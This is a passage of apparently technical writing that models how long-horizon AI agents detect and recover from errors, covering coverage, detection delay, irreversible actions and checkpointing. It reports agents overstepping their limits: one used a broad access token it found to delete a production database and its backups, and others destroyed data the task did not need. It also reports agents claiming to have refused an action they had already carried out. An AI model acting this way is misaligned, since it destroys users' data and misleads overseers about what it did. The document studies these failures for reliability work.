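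A task can also succeed without the error being repaired. *SecondChance* (2026) separately records whether an agent corrects an inherited error, whether it recovers completely, and whether it passes the task's own test. In AppWorld, an environment of simulated everyday apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the test had left the original error in place. Agents can also correct errors without recovering completely. Given a repair plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of its errors in τ²-bench but never recovered completely. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries without a plan and 27% with one. Both the success rate after an injected error and the number of corrected errors can therefore overstate how often agents recover completely.

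Some ways of scoring these tests hide the recovery rate. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks that restart agents from a checkpoint, try several recovery actions, and check whether repeated experiments pick the same best action. Suppose one pair of actions succeeds with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and another pair with 0.2 and 0.1. With one trial of each action, the better action wins outright 18% of the time in both pairs, since 0.9 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.9. Ties are also equally common in both pairs, and Xu and colleagues prove that the win and tie rates match for any number of trials. If every action fails, they all tie at zero and the benchmark appears perfectly stable. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the success probability itself.

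*Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) defines an agent's recovery regret as its extra loss compared with the best recovery method tested. The best method should then have a regret of zero, but the lowest value listed is 1.87. The paper's "recovery rate" is the rate of task success, so it cannot give a value for r or c.

Replay can also measure the effect of a particular remedy. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-14B on household tasks in a text game and showed it an outdated observation a quarter of the way through. They then split the run into two copies from the same state. In one, the agent carried on. In the other, the harness refreshed the observation by checking the surroundings again and giving the agent the current one. The model's choices were deterministic, so any difference in outcome came from the refresh. They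 counted a run as rescued if only the refreshed copy succeeded, and as harmed if only the other copy did.

The average benefit of a remedy is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, and averages alone cannot separate the two. If 70% of runs succeed without a remedy and 73% with it, the remedy may have rescued 3% of the runs and harmed none, or rescued 30% and harmed 27%. An ordinary log cannot separate them either, because each run either had the remedy or did not. Xiao and colleagues used their paired runs to train a rule that refreshes only when a rescue looks likely enough. In 300 test runs, the rule raised the number of successes from 211 to 220 and never interfered with a run whose observations were correct. Seven of the nine extra successes came from the 75 runs with the most outdated observations.

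The drawback of this control is that the researchers chose the error. The harness inserts the outdated observation, so the error is not the agent's own mistake, and the experiment doesn't measure how often such errors arise. Like *AndroidFlux*, it measures what happens after a specified error, so q has to be estimated from ordinary runs.

The same error message can lead to different recovery rates depending on where it appears in the conversation. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) followed an analysis plan set in advance and gave 13 open models the same error text in different places. The placement changed both the models' next action and how often they completed the task. When the harness deleted the failed call from the history, Llama models often misjudged whether to stop. Keeping the failed call and putting the error in a new user message avoided this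 problem, although it was not the best choice for every model.

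## Detection delay and imperfect recovery

An agent may leave an error unrepaired because it never noticed the error or because it noticed but failed to repair it correctly. Most measured recovery rates don't distinguish these cases, although they call for different remedies. Computer engineers had to separate them when they began building machines with spare parts, because a spare helps only if the machine detects the fault and switches over correctly. Engineers call the probability that it does both the coverage.

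### Coverage in duplicated computers

Bouricius, Carter and Schneider introduced coverage in 1969. In *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell rank this as the major event in the reliability modelling of the period. Arnold (1973), in *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model*, applied coverage to repairable duplicated systems. In these systems, only two faults together are supposed to be able to stop the service. Arnold showed that even a few single faults that stop it can severely shorten the mean time to failure.

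Frattini, Bovenzi and colleagues, in *Reliability Indices*, set out a Markov chain for such a system. Each of two units fails at rate L per hour, and a repair takes 1/M hours on average. While both units work, faults arrive at rate 2L. The system survives a fault with probability c and carries on with one unit, and otherwise it fails at once. While one unit works, either the repair finishes (rate M) or the second unit fails too (rate L). If T₂ and T₁ are the mean times to failure with two units and one unit working, and L and M are constant, then

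T₂ = 1/(2L) + cT₁ and T₁ = 1/(L + M) + [M/(L + M)]T₂.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

T₂ = (L + M + 2Lc) / (2L(L + M(1 − c))).

The table uses L = 0.001, so that one unit alone lasts 1,000 hours on average.

| Coverage c | Mean time to failure, one-hour repairs | Mean time to failure, half-hour repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501,500 hours | 1,001,500 hours |
| 0.999 | 250,700 hours | 333,800 hours |
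| 0.99 | 45,600 hours | 47,700 hours |
| 0.9 | 4,960 hours | 4,980 hours |
| 0.5 | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

The second unit multiplies the system's life by about 500 if coverage is perfect, but by only five if coverage is 0.9. At 0.5 the second unit adds nothing, because two units produce twice as many faults and half of those faults are fatal. Faster repair helps much only when coverage is very high. At a coverage of 0.9, about 99% of system failures come from a single fatal fault, before any repair can start.

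*ECE/CS 541*, a set of lecture slides on computer system analysis (Sanders, 2006), gives an example of this result in which lowering coverage by 0.001 cuts the gain from duplication tenfold. The example assumes that the repair rate is about 10,000 times the failure rate. In the table, the repair rate is 1,000 times the failure rate, and the same change only halves the gain.

### Unnoticed and noticed errors

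Avižienis, Laprie and Randell call an error latent if it is present but nothing has detected it. Agents need the same distinction, so the error state of the three-state model splits in two. An agent with an unnoticed error notices it with probability d per step, and an agent with a noticed error repairs it with probability g per step. Either kind of error becomes fatal with probability b per step:

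| From | To clean | To unnoticed error | To noticed error | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 | 0 |
| Unnoticed error | 0 | 1 − d − b | d | b |
| Noticed error | g | 0 | 1 − g − b | b |

Coverage is now the chance of noticing the error before it becomes fatal, times the chance of then repairing it in time:

c = d/(d + b) × g/(g + b).

With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, as in the earlier examples, and with d = 0.1 and g = 0.45, the agent notices two thirds of its errors in time and repairs nine tenths of those, so c is 0.6. The chance of losing the task on any required step is q(1 − c), or 1.2%. The long-run hazard per step taken is slightly lower, 1.03%, because the agent spends some of its steps in error. The next table changes one rate at a time and gives T50 in required steps.

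| Change | Errors noticed in time | Coverage | Loss per required step | T50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.60 | 1.20% | 57 |
| Repair twice as fast (g = 0.9) | 67% | 0.63 | 1.11% | 62 |
| Notice twice as fast (d = 0.2) | 80% | 0.72 | 0.84% | 82 |
| Make half as many errors (q = 0.015) | 67% | 0.60 | 0.60% | 115 |
| Notice four times as fast (d = 0.4) | 89% | 0.80 | 0.60% | 115 |
| Notice as fast as possible (d = 0.95) | 95% | 0.855 | 0.44% | 159 |

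Halving the error rate q raises T50 here as much as noticing errors four times as fast. Doubling the detection rate d can never match halving q, whatever the other rates, because halving q halves every kind of loss, while faster detection doesn't reduce losses from errors that the agent notices but fails to repair. The last row shows the limit of faster detection, which gives the same T50 as dividing q by about 2.8.

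An agent that rarely notices its errors has more to gain from better checking. With d = 0.01, T50 is only 27 steps, and raising d to 0.1 more than doubles it. Reducing errors would give the same gain only if q fell by more than half.

The stage that holds agents back appears to differ between kinds of task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* used language models to read each agent's reasoning after its first mistake and record whether the agent ever acknowledged it. In 38.5% of runs, the agent never did. Software agents overlooked the mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, whereas command-line agents usually noticed it. Yet software agents recovered far more often because of their tests. In the terms of the model, software agents depend on their surroundings for d, while command-line agents have a low g. The paper treats these contrasts as directional,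 and its method can miss mistakes that an agent noticed but did not mention in its written reasoning.

Agents also sometimes recover without passing through the noticed state. Of the 725 repaired errors that Duan and colleagues recorded, 172 showed no visible sign that the agent had recognized the error. In one kind of case, an agent keeps switching between the pages of two products, learns nothing new, and then picks the one that fits the budget without ever mentioning the loop. Modeling this requires a direct transition from the unnoticed error state to the clean state. If such transitions account for the same share of repairs in the worked example (24%), coverage rises from 0.60 to 0.66.

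They also make d hard to estimate. In their NASA tutorial *Techniques for Modeling the Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Butler and Johnson (1995) warn that a model that depends on unmeasurable rates is useless, however elegantly it describes the system. A log may let us estimate c but not d and g separately.

### The cost of delay

Suppose an agent always notices an error exactly D steps after making it and then repairs it at once. The error must stay harmless for D steps, so coverage is (1 − b)^D. With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05:

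| Delay D | Coverage | Loss per required step | T50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 95% | 0.15% | 462 |
| 5 steps | 77% | 0.68% | 102 |
| 10 steps | 60% | 1.20% | 57 |
| 20 steps | 36% | 1.92% | 36 |
| 50 steps | 8% | 2.77% | 25 |
| Never notices | 0% | 3.00% | 23 |

For short delays, the loss per step is roughly qbD, so halving the delay reduces it nearly as much as halving the error rate. When the delay is longer than about 20 steps, shortening it helps little unless the reduction is large, because most errors have already become fatal by the time they are detected.

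Real delays vary, and their average alone does not determine coverage. If half of all errors came to light after one step and half after 19, the average would still be 10 steps, but coverage would be 66% instead of 60%, because the quick half gains more than the slow half loses. Butler and Johnson report that recovery times in experiments on fault-tolerant computers did not follow an exponential distribution, the continuous-time equivalent of a constant rate per step. They therefore put the measured distribution into the model. The same is advisable for agents, whose repair times also fit a single rate badly.

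An agent that checks its work only when it has finished has a delay that grows with the task. An error in the last step waits no time at all, and one in the first step waits for the whole run. If the final check finds and repairs everything that is still repairable, the agent succeeds whenever no error has become fatal by then. That is the survival formula with r = 0, which for these rates is

2.5 × 0.97^N − 1.5 × 0.95^N,

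compared with 0.97^N for an agent that never checks.

The final check raises success from 54% to 82% at 20 steps, and from 0.2% to 0.6% at 200 steps. On long tasks the second term vanishes and the check multiplies success by 2.5. This lets the agent run about 30 more steps at the same success rate, because 0.97^30 is about 0.4. The hazard still climbs to 3% per step, the same as without the check. The 2.5 multiplier is also optimistic, because it treats several open errors as one. If each error can become fatal separately, the multiplier is about 1.8, which allows about 20 more steps.

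Checking every ten steps works much better. The next check comes four or five steps after an error, on average, coverage is about 80%, and T50 is about 117 steps regardless of task length. A final check is still useful because it catches errors made after the last regular check.

In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the median distance from the original error to the final wrong output, or to the end of the run, was 67% of the run, which is about 20 steps in a 30-step run. This overstates the typical delay because it covers only errors that ended in failure, but it shows that a small error can often cause damage over most of a run.

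### False alarms and failed repairs

The calculations so far assume that checks never flag correct work. Because most steps are correct, even an accurate checker raises many false alarms. If 3% of steps are wrong, and a checker flags 90% of the wrong steps and 5% of the correct ones, only 36% of its alarms are genuine.

Some false alarms only waste time, but others lead the agent to "repair" something that was right. Suppose a checker doubles the noticing rate in the worked example from 0.1 to 0.2, which raises T50 from 57 to 82 steps. If it also flags 5% of clean steps, and one in ten of these false alarms leads to a new error, the error rate rises from 3% to 3.5% and T50 is only 70. If one in four led to a new error, the checker would have almost no benefit.

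Duan and colleagues therefore treat each alarm as a choice between intervening and waiting. Waiting gives the agent a chance to correct itself, and many self-corrections happen within two or three steps. At b = 0.05, about 10% of repairable errors become unrepairable during a two-step wait. That loss is acceptable if intervening often disrupts the agent, but waiting is much riskier if the open error could delete data, because b is much higher for such errors.

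Trying to recover a computer component after an error may also make the system less reliable unless error detection is nearly perfect. Dugan and Trivedi (1989) found this in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Faulttolerant Systems*, which compared assuming that the error is temporary and trying to recover with disconnecting the component straight away. If the fault is still there, the component may produce an undetected error, and this risk can outweigh the benefit of keeping the component.

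An agent faces a similar choice between patching a piece of work and redoing it. Suppose 30% of its apparent repairs leave the error in place, and the chain returns to the unnoticed state. In the worked example, coverage then falls from 0.60 to 0.51, and T50 from 57 steps to 47. This assumes the agent is as likely to notice the error the second time, which is optimistic if it now believes it has fixed it.

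A second error may also occur before the system has recovered from the first. Butler and Johnson model three computers that vote on every result. When one fails, the other two outvote it while the system identifies which one to remove. If another fails during that time, which they call a near-coincident failure, the model treats the whole system as failed. With their figures of one failure per computer every 10,000 hours and a recovery time of 1/10,000 of an hour, the chance of a second failure during a given recovery is about two in a hundred million.

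The chance of a second error before recovery is far higher for agents, because they err often and recover slowly. In the worked example an error lasts eight steps on average, and an agent that errs at 3% per step has about a 22% chance of making another error in eight steps. If a second error were always fatal, as Butler and Johnson conservatively assume for computers, coverage would drop from 0.60 to 0.47. If it only sent an agent repairing the first error back to the unnoticed state, coverage would be 0.59. Most agent errors are probably closer to the milder case, although the calculation also assumes that an agent in error keeps making mistakes at its usual rate.

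### Errors that no check finds

In experiments on computers, some faults never get the right response, whereas a constant noticing rate implies that an agent would eventually notice any error that stayed harmless for long enough. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe how to measure coverage by planting faults in a system and timing its response. They treat coverage as a function of time, C(t), the share of faults that the system has handled within time t. The curve rises and then usually levels off below 1 because of the faults that never get the right response. When an experiment ends, a fault with no response may be one that the system would have handled later or never. Agent logs have the same problem with errors that are still open when a run ends.

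The level at which the curve flattens limits T50. If 30% of an agent's errors are invisible to it and unnoticed errors eventually become fatal, coverage can't exceed 0.7. With q = 0.03, the loss per required step is then at least 0.9%, and T50 is at most 77 steps even if the agent notices and repairs every other error immediately.

Repeating a check does not help with errors the checker cannot detect. Five independent checks that each find half of all errors would together miss only 3%. If the checker cannot detect 30% of errors and each check finds half of the rest, the five checks miss 32%. Undetectable errors are likely when the checker is the same model as the agent, or a similar one, because a misreading that seemed right during the work may seem right again on review.

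Engineers had this worry before there were electronic computers. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell quote Dionysius Lardner, who wrote in 1834 about Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Lardner advised having separate and independent computers (people, at that time) do the same calculation, preferably by different methods.

Agents get much of their independent checking from their environment. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that agents usually noticed a mistake only after an error message appeared. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught it in only about one run in seven. Tests and error messages help because they do not depend on the agent's beliefs about what it has done. Wang and colleagues judged that independent reviewers who read the evidence already in the record, and checks of the agent's beliefs against its environment, could have caught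 most of the failures they studied. They did not run such reviewers, so the number of errors these would have caught is unknown.

### How accurately models locate errors

TRAVERSE's human labels make it possible to test reviewers directly. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports a test in which six general-purpose models were given complete runs and asked to find the first mistake in each. The table shows the best result on each kind of task.

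| Task | Average length | Exact step found | Failed or flawed runs in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 28 steps | 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 51% |
| Computer use | 33 steps | 32.3% (GPT-5.5) | 75% |
| Biological data analysis | 10 steps | 63.2% (GPT-5.5) | 37% |

Recovery is often still possible when an alarm comes slightly late. At b = 0.05, a three-step delay loses only about 14% of errors. GPT-5.5 identified the exact step of the mistake in 21.9% of the flawed software runs and came within three steps of it in 48.7%. A random guess in a 28-step run would come that close up to a quarter of the time. Only some of GPT-5.5's near misses would work as late alarms, because a guess that is too early flags a correct step.

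The paper also concluded that telling flawed runs from clean ones is much easier for the judges than finding the step. Its evidence is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that are flawed) with recall (the share of flawed runs that the judge flags). The best judge scored 70% on software and 88% on computer use, but so many of the runs are flawed that flagging every run would score about 68% and 86%. The judges did clearly better than this only on data analysis, where the best judge scored 80% and flagging every run would score 54%.

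The published precision and recall also imply false-alarm rates. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the flawed software runs but also flagged about 55% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the clean runs but caught 32% of the flawed ones. An agent that stopped to look for a mistake whenever GPT-5.5 flagged a run would interrupt more than half of its clean runs. The judges were also given the whole run, whereas a checker that works during a run has only the steps so far. The strongest models of late 2026 were not among the six and may do better.

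Training improves error detection more than model size does. TRAVERSE trains Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. Scout first learns to imitate analyses of each step, written by another model that could see the correct labels. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on the share of correct steps it passes multiplied by the share of wrong steps it catches. The multiplication matters because most steps are correct. If a model never flagged anything, the average of the two shares would be one half, but their product would be zero.

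Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models on 258 runs that were not in its training data. It could also locate mistakes in biological data analysis, although it was trained only on software and computer-use runs.

Scout raises task success through a different use, choosing among finished attempts. On the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, choosing the attempt Scout rated highest out of five gave 90.2% success, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% when choosing from the same attempts, about five tasks fewer than Scout. On 500 software tasks, Scout raised success from 75.6% to 78.0%.

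Selection of this kind is a final check that discards bad runs but doesn't repair them, so it can't help if every attempt at a long task has failed. These gains don't determine d. Estimating d would require a test that lets the agent act on Scout's alarms during a run and counts false alarms.

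## Irreversible actions

Faster detection and better repair help only with mistakes that leave something to repair. An agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong person loses the task when it sends the email, and noticing one step later changes nothing. The direct loss rate a, the chance per step that a clean agent fails at once, adds such actions to the three-state model:

| From | To clean | To error | To failed |
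|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q − a | q | a |
| Error | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### The ceiling on survival

The hazard at any step is the average of a and b, weighted by the shares of surviving runs that are clean and in error. If b is at least as large as a, the hazard never drops below a. This is a mild condition, since an agent in error can take the same irreversible actions as a clean one. Survival therefore obeys

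S(N) ≤ (1 − a)^N.

This bound does not depend on the recovery rate. With a = 0.001, T50 is at most about 693 steps, even for an agent that immediately repairs every reversible mistake.

How much the ceiling matters depends on how many errors the agent leaves unrepaired. On each required step, the agent loses the task with probability a + q(1 − c), where c is the coverage. With q = 0.03:

| Coverage c | T50 with a = 0 | T50 with a = 0.001 |
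|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 57 | 53 |
| 0.83 | 138 | 115 |
| 0.95 | 462 | 277 |
| 0.99 | 2,310 | 533 |
| 1 | no limit | 693 |

Irreversible actions add little to the losses of an agent that repairs 60% of its errors. They do as much damage as unrepaired errors when coverage, the share of errors repaired, reaches about 0.97, and improving recovery beyond that point helps little. Duan and colleagues measured a coverage of about 0.55 on desktop tasks, so agents like theirs still have much to gain from better recovery unless a is much larger than 0.001.

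### Kinds of irreversibility

Some actions are irreversible because nothing can undo their effects, such as sending a message that someone has since read. These actions raise a, and they raise b when the agent is already in error. Noticing the mistake afterward does not reverse the effect. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, found that some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

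Other effects can be undone, but only with too much time or effort. An engineer might be able to rebuild a corrupted table from paper records in a month. This kind of irreversibility lowers r. If the repair takes longer than the run can last, r is zero in practice and the agent never leaves the error state.

An effect may also be easy to undo at first but become permanent if nobody notices in time, as when a system empties its trash folder after 30 days. This raises b for unnoticed errors. If the action stays reversible for W steps and the agent notices a mistake with probability d per step, it catches the mistake in time with probability 1 − (1 − d)^W. With d = 0.1, a window of 10 steps catches 65% of mistakes and a window of 50 steps catches 99.5%. A longer window doesn't help if nobody is checking, because d is then zero.

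Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes. The table's last column adds the rate that each class mainly affects.

| Class | What recovery requires | Share of tools | Rate affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | 62% | None |
| Restorable | A saved earlier state that the agent can write back | 6% | r stays high |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | 3% | r, at a price |
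| Hard to recover | Another person, or unlimited effort | 7% | r is low |
| Irreversible | Impossible | 21% | a |

These labels are drafts. Sufi rated 148 of the tools with an AI system's help, agreeing with the draft on 75 and choosing a less reversible class for 67. The right class can depend on circumstances. In the tested browser versions, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and restored unsaved formatted text in none of them. The shares count tools rather than calls, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent does something irreversible.

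### Checked commit points

If every step carries the risk a, exposure grows with the length of the task. Many tasks need only a few irreversible actions, though. A coding agent can edit and test a private copy for a thousand steps and publish it once. Suppose a task has K such commit points, a check reduces the chance of a wrong commit to e, and all other steps are reversible. The chance of success is then

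(1 − e)^K × (1 − q(1 − c))^N.

The first factor does not depend on N. Five checked commits with a 1% risk of failure each have a 0.95 probability of no failure, while 1,000 exposed steps at 0.1% each have a probability of 0.37. Each commit is ten times as risky as an exposed step, but there are 200 times as many exposed steps.

The loss from irreversible actions is bounded only if K stays fixed as tasks get longer. An agent that commits once every 50 steps makes 20 commits in 1,000 steps, and its chance of avoiding a wrong commit is 0.82. That chance decays towards zero as the task gets longer, but slowly, and half of such runs reach about 3,450 steps without a wrong commit.

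The second factor also decays as the task gets longer, unless the agent repairs every recoverable error. With q = 0.03 and a coverage of 0.99, an agent with five checked commits completes a 1,000-step task 70% of the time. If every step instead carried a 0.1% risk of an irreversible error, the agent would complete the task 27% of the time.

The residual error e is the chance that the agent proposes a wrong commit times the chance that the check misses it. If 5% of proposed commits are wrong and the check misses a fifth of those, e is 1%. A second check with the same miss rate cuts e to 0.2% if its misses are independent of the first check's, but only to 0.8% if it misses four fifths of what the first check missed. Wang and colleagues recommend directly measuring how often the two checks miss the same errors.

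The approval must also match the action. Wang and colleagues describe cases where the tests pass on one version but the agent releases the next, or a person approves one set of arguments but the agent sends another.

### A deleted production database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the database and its volume-level backups in a single call. The outage lasted 30 hours.

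*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated deletion as a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's computer that gave access to the whole account, and used it to send Railway a deletion request. Railway's system carried out the request immediately, with no way to undo it. The same deletion made through Railway's dashboard would have been delayed for 48 hours.

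OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". Tom's Hardware reported that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. The call was a transition from clean to failed for PocketOS and its agent, but an error with a slow repair for Railway, which could still reach the data. Incident records written in the first days can therefore overstate a.

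Railway now also delays deletions requested through its API, including deletions of backups, by 48 hours. This turns a direct loss into a recoverable error. If someone has a 10% chance per hour of noticing a missing database, they will catch 99.4% of mistaken deletions within 48 hours. A token limited to the work at hand could have blocked the call, and Railway already offered narrower tokens.

### Harm in runs that succeed

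PocketOS noticed its loss immediately, but a loss can be harder to notice when an agent destroys something its task does not need and then finishes the task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* includes a safety audit of all 2,518 TRAVERSE runs. A keyword scan picked out suspicious actions, and a language model judged each one against the whole run. The audit flagged 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

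In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark scored the run as solved. Between 3 and 14 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which language model judged them. Human annotators had marked 54% of the 65 unsafe steps as correct, so step labels also miss much of this harm.

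The failed state cannot represent a run in which the agent causes irreversible harm, because the agent can still complete the task. The chain has to track harm separately, so every state has a harmed copy, and no transition leads from a harmed copy back to an unharmed one. A success score counts completed runs whether or not they caused harm. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish completing a task from completing it with only authorised actions and all required conditions intact.

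In the audit, three quarters of the 65 unsafe actions, or about 49, were irreversible. Over about 75,600 steps, that is roughly 0.065% per step. At that rate, 48% of runs would contain at least one irreversible unsafe action by step 1,000, whatever their success rate. This extrapolation assumes a steady rate, but the rate may rise with run length, because many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the agent cleared files or freed resources to keep going.

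### Why a is poorly measured

Most annotated runs take place where an agent can do little lasting damage. Wang and colleagues found that in 92 of their 95 failed runs, no action touched a shared or third-party system. Their corpora consist of question answering and programming in sandboxes, so external harm was rare because of the test environment, not because of how the agents behaved.

An error rate per step may still mislead when agents can change outside systems. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated company where only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything external, and both were mistakes. The agent renamed its own account and sent a message to the wrong person. These mistakes made up 2% of all actions but 100% of external actions, and a task with more external actions would have a very different error rate per step.

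Reports from deployment usually lack a denominator. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 had deleted user files in "a handful" of cases when it ran with full access and no sandbox. The model tried to redefine a variable that points to the user's home directory and wiped the directory instead. OpenAI called such cases extremely rare, but estimating *a* from them requires the number of steps the model took with full access.

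Laboratory tests estimate the chance that an agent takes a destructive action in a risky situation. The direct loss rate is that chance multiplied by how often risky situations arise, which can be measured only from logs of real use. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, requests such as "clean the folder" can involve commands that destroy data. OpenAI trained that model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI also tests GPT-5.5 on preserving users' changes and avoiding accidental destruction.

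### What checking costs

A check is worthwhile if it prevents more loss, on average, than the work it adds. Suppose losing the task wastes 1,000 steps of work, and a check catches 80% of wrong actions and takes 5 steps on average, including false alarms. Checking a commit that is wrong 5% of the time saves 40 steps on average, but checking an ordinary step with a 0.1% risk of error saves only 0.8, less than the 5 the check takes. The break-even risk is about 0.6%. It falls as the potential loss grows, so it can be much lower for an action that could destroy a company's records.

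Choosing which actions to check is harder than this calculation suggests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs, containing 8,761 tool calls, through a gate that requires human approval for risky actions. It would have required approval for 1,904 calls, more than one in five, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a request. Requiring approval only for the most severe actions would have cut the requests to 1,087. But in 29 runs where an attacker had manipulated the agent into a harmful action, this narrower rule caught 9 of the actions, while the gate caught all 29. The gate's advantage depends partly on treating every web page as a possible source of attack. A replay also cannot show whether people would read the requests or approve them out of habit.

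Blocking good actions also does harm. In work by Zanolini that Wang and colleagues cite, a payment-approval rule that counted independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted monitors' votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. *POLAR* (2026) tested a gate that vetoes any call without an acceptable way to reverse it. Average reward rose for four of the six airline-booking agents, a modest result given that most actions in that setting can be reversed.

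*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports the clearest measured benefit. It studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. A gate withheld destructive actions until the agent cited evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed a second time. This cut over-correction by about 72% for agents built on GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3. A written instruction to present such evidence first, with no gate, cut it by about 69%, so much of the gain did not require blocking any tool. Even with the gate, more than a quarter of the over-correction remained, so e can remain well above zero after a check.

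Delaying an action sometimes takes less work than checking it immediately. Wang and colleagues point out that if an agent can hold back its external effects until the end, nobody has to undo them. Holding back five emails and reviewing them together turns five commits into one, although the reviewer has more to read at once. Delay adds waiting time, and it doesn't work when the next step needs a reply. An agent that books a hotel around a flight cannot postpone buying the ticket if the price or the seat may disappear.

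## Checkpoints, rollback and undo

An agent that notices a mistake in its own work can fix the mistake and its effects, or it can roll back, which means returning to a saved copy, called a checkpoint, and redoing the work from there. With a rollback, the agent doesn't have to work out everything the mistake affected, but it loses any good work done since the checkpoint. If every rollback succeeds, errors add steps but don't make the task fail, and the number of extra steps depends on how far back the agent has to go.

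### Starting over

Suppose the agent notices every error at once but has saved nothing, so each error sends it back to the first step. Let W(N) be the average number of steps, including wasted ones, that it needs to get N steps right in a row. It first needs N − 1 right in a row and then takes one more step, which is wrong with probability 1 − p and sends it back to the start. Therefore

W(N) = W(N − 1) + 1 + (1 − p)W(N).

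Solving for W(N) gives (W(N − 1) + 1)/p. Since W(0) = 0, W(N) is the sum 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^N, which equals

W(N) = (p^−N − 1)/(1 − p).

At p = 0.99, a 100-step task takes about 173 steps on average and a 1,000-step task about 2.3 million. The agent always finishes eventually, but the average number of steps grows exponentially with task length. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error is about one in 23,000, and the agent has to keep trying until it does.

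If the agent has a step budget, this extra work can make it run out of steps and fail. An agent allowed twice as many steps as the task requires finishes a 100-step task 73% of the time and a 1,000-step task 0.05% of the time.

### Choosing the interval

With a checkpoint every k steps, an error costs at most the work since the last checkpoint. If saving a checkpoint takes as long as C steps of work, the average total is

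(N/k) × (W(k) + C),

which grows in proportion to N.

The best k balances two kinds of waste. Let q = 1 − p be the error rate. In a stretch of k steps, an error occurs with probability of about qk and wastes about half the stretch. Each required step therefore carries about C/k of saving and qk/2 of lost work. Frequent checkpoints raise the first amount and rare ones raise the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

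k = √(2C/q).

Engineers call this the Young–Daly interval, after John Young and John Daly, who derived it for long computer jobs. If a checkpoint takes as much work as two steps and 1% of steps go wrong, the interval is 20 steps. The table shows the average work for a task that requires 1,000 steps.

| Checkpoint interval | Steps spent saving | Steps of lost work | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
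| 5 | 400 | 31 | 1,431 |
| 10 | 200 | 57 | 1,257 |
| 20 | 100 | 113 | 1,213 |
| 50 | 40 | 306 | 1,346 |
| 100 | 20 | 732 | 1,752 |
| No checkpoints | 0 | 2.3 million | 2.3 million |

The total changes little near the minimum. With an interval of 10 or 50 steps, it is at most 11% higher than with an interval of 20, so the rough estimate of q that a handful of logs provides is good enough. The total also varies little from run to run. At an interval of 20, its standard deviation is about 42 steps, so a budget of 2,000 steps is practically always enough.

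### Spoiled checkpoints

These figures assume that the agent notices errors immediately. If it notices each one five steps late and saves a checkpoint every 20 steps, about a quarter of errors occur in the last five steps before a checkpoint and are saved in it. Restoring that checkpoint brings the error back.

If the agent keeps only its latest checkpoint and has no other way to remove the error, it can finish a 1,000-step task only if it makes no mistake in the 250 steps just before a checkpoint. The multiplication rule applies again, but to a quarter of the steps, so the chance of that is 0.99^250, or 8%, and T50 is about 280 steps.

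Keeping older checkpoints solves the problem if the agent can tell which ones predate the error. Each error then wastes about five more steps, and the average total rises from 1,213 to about 1,270 steps. The best checkpoint interval hardly changes, because the delay adds the same waste at any interval. Longer delays require more checkpoints. If the agent notices an error with probability 0.1 per step, 12% of errors stay unnoticed for more than 20 steps and 1.5% for more than 40. The desktop repairs that Duan and colleagues recorded came up to 78 steps after the error, so an agent would need to keep several checkpoints at this interval, and possibly all of them.

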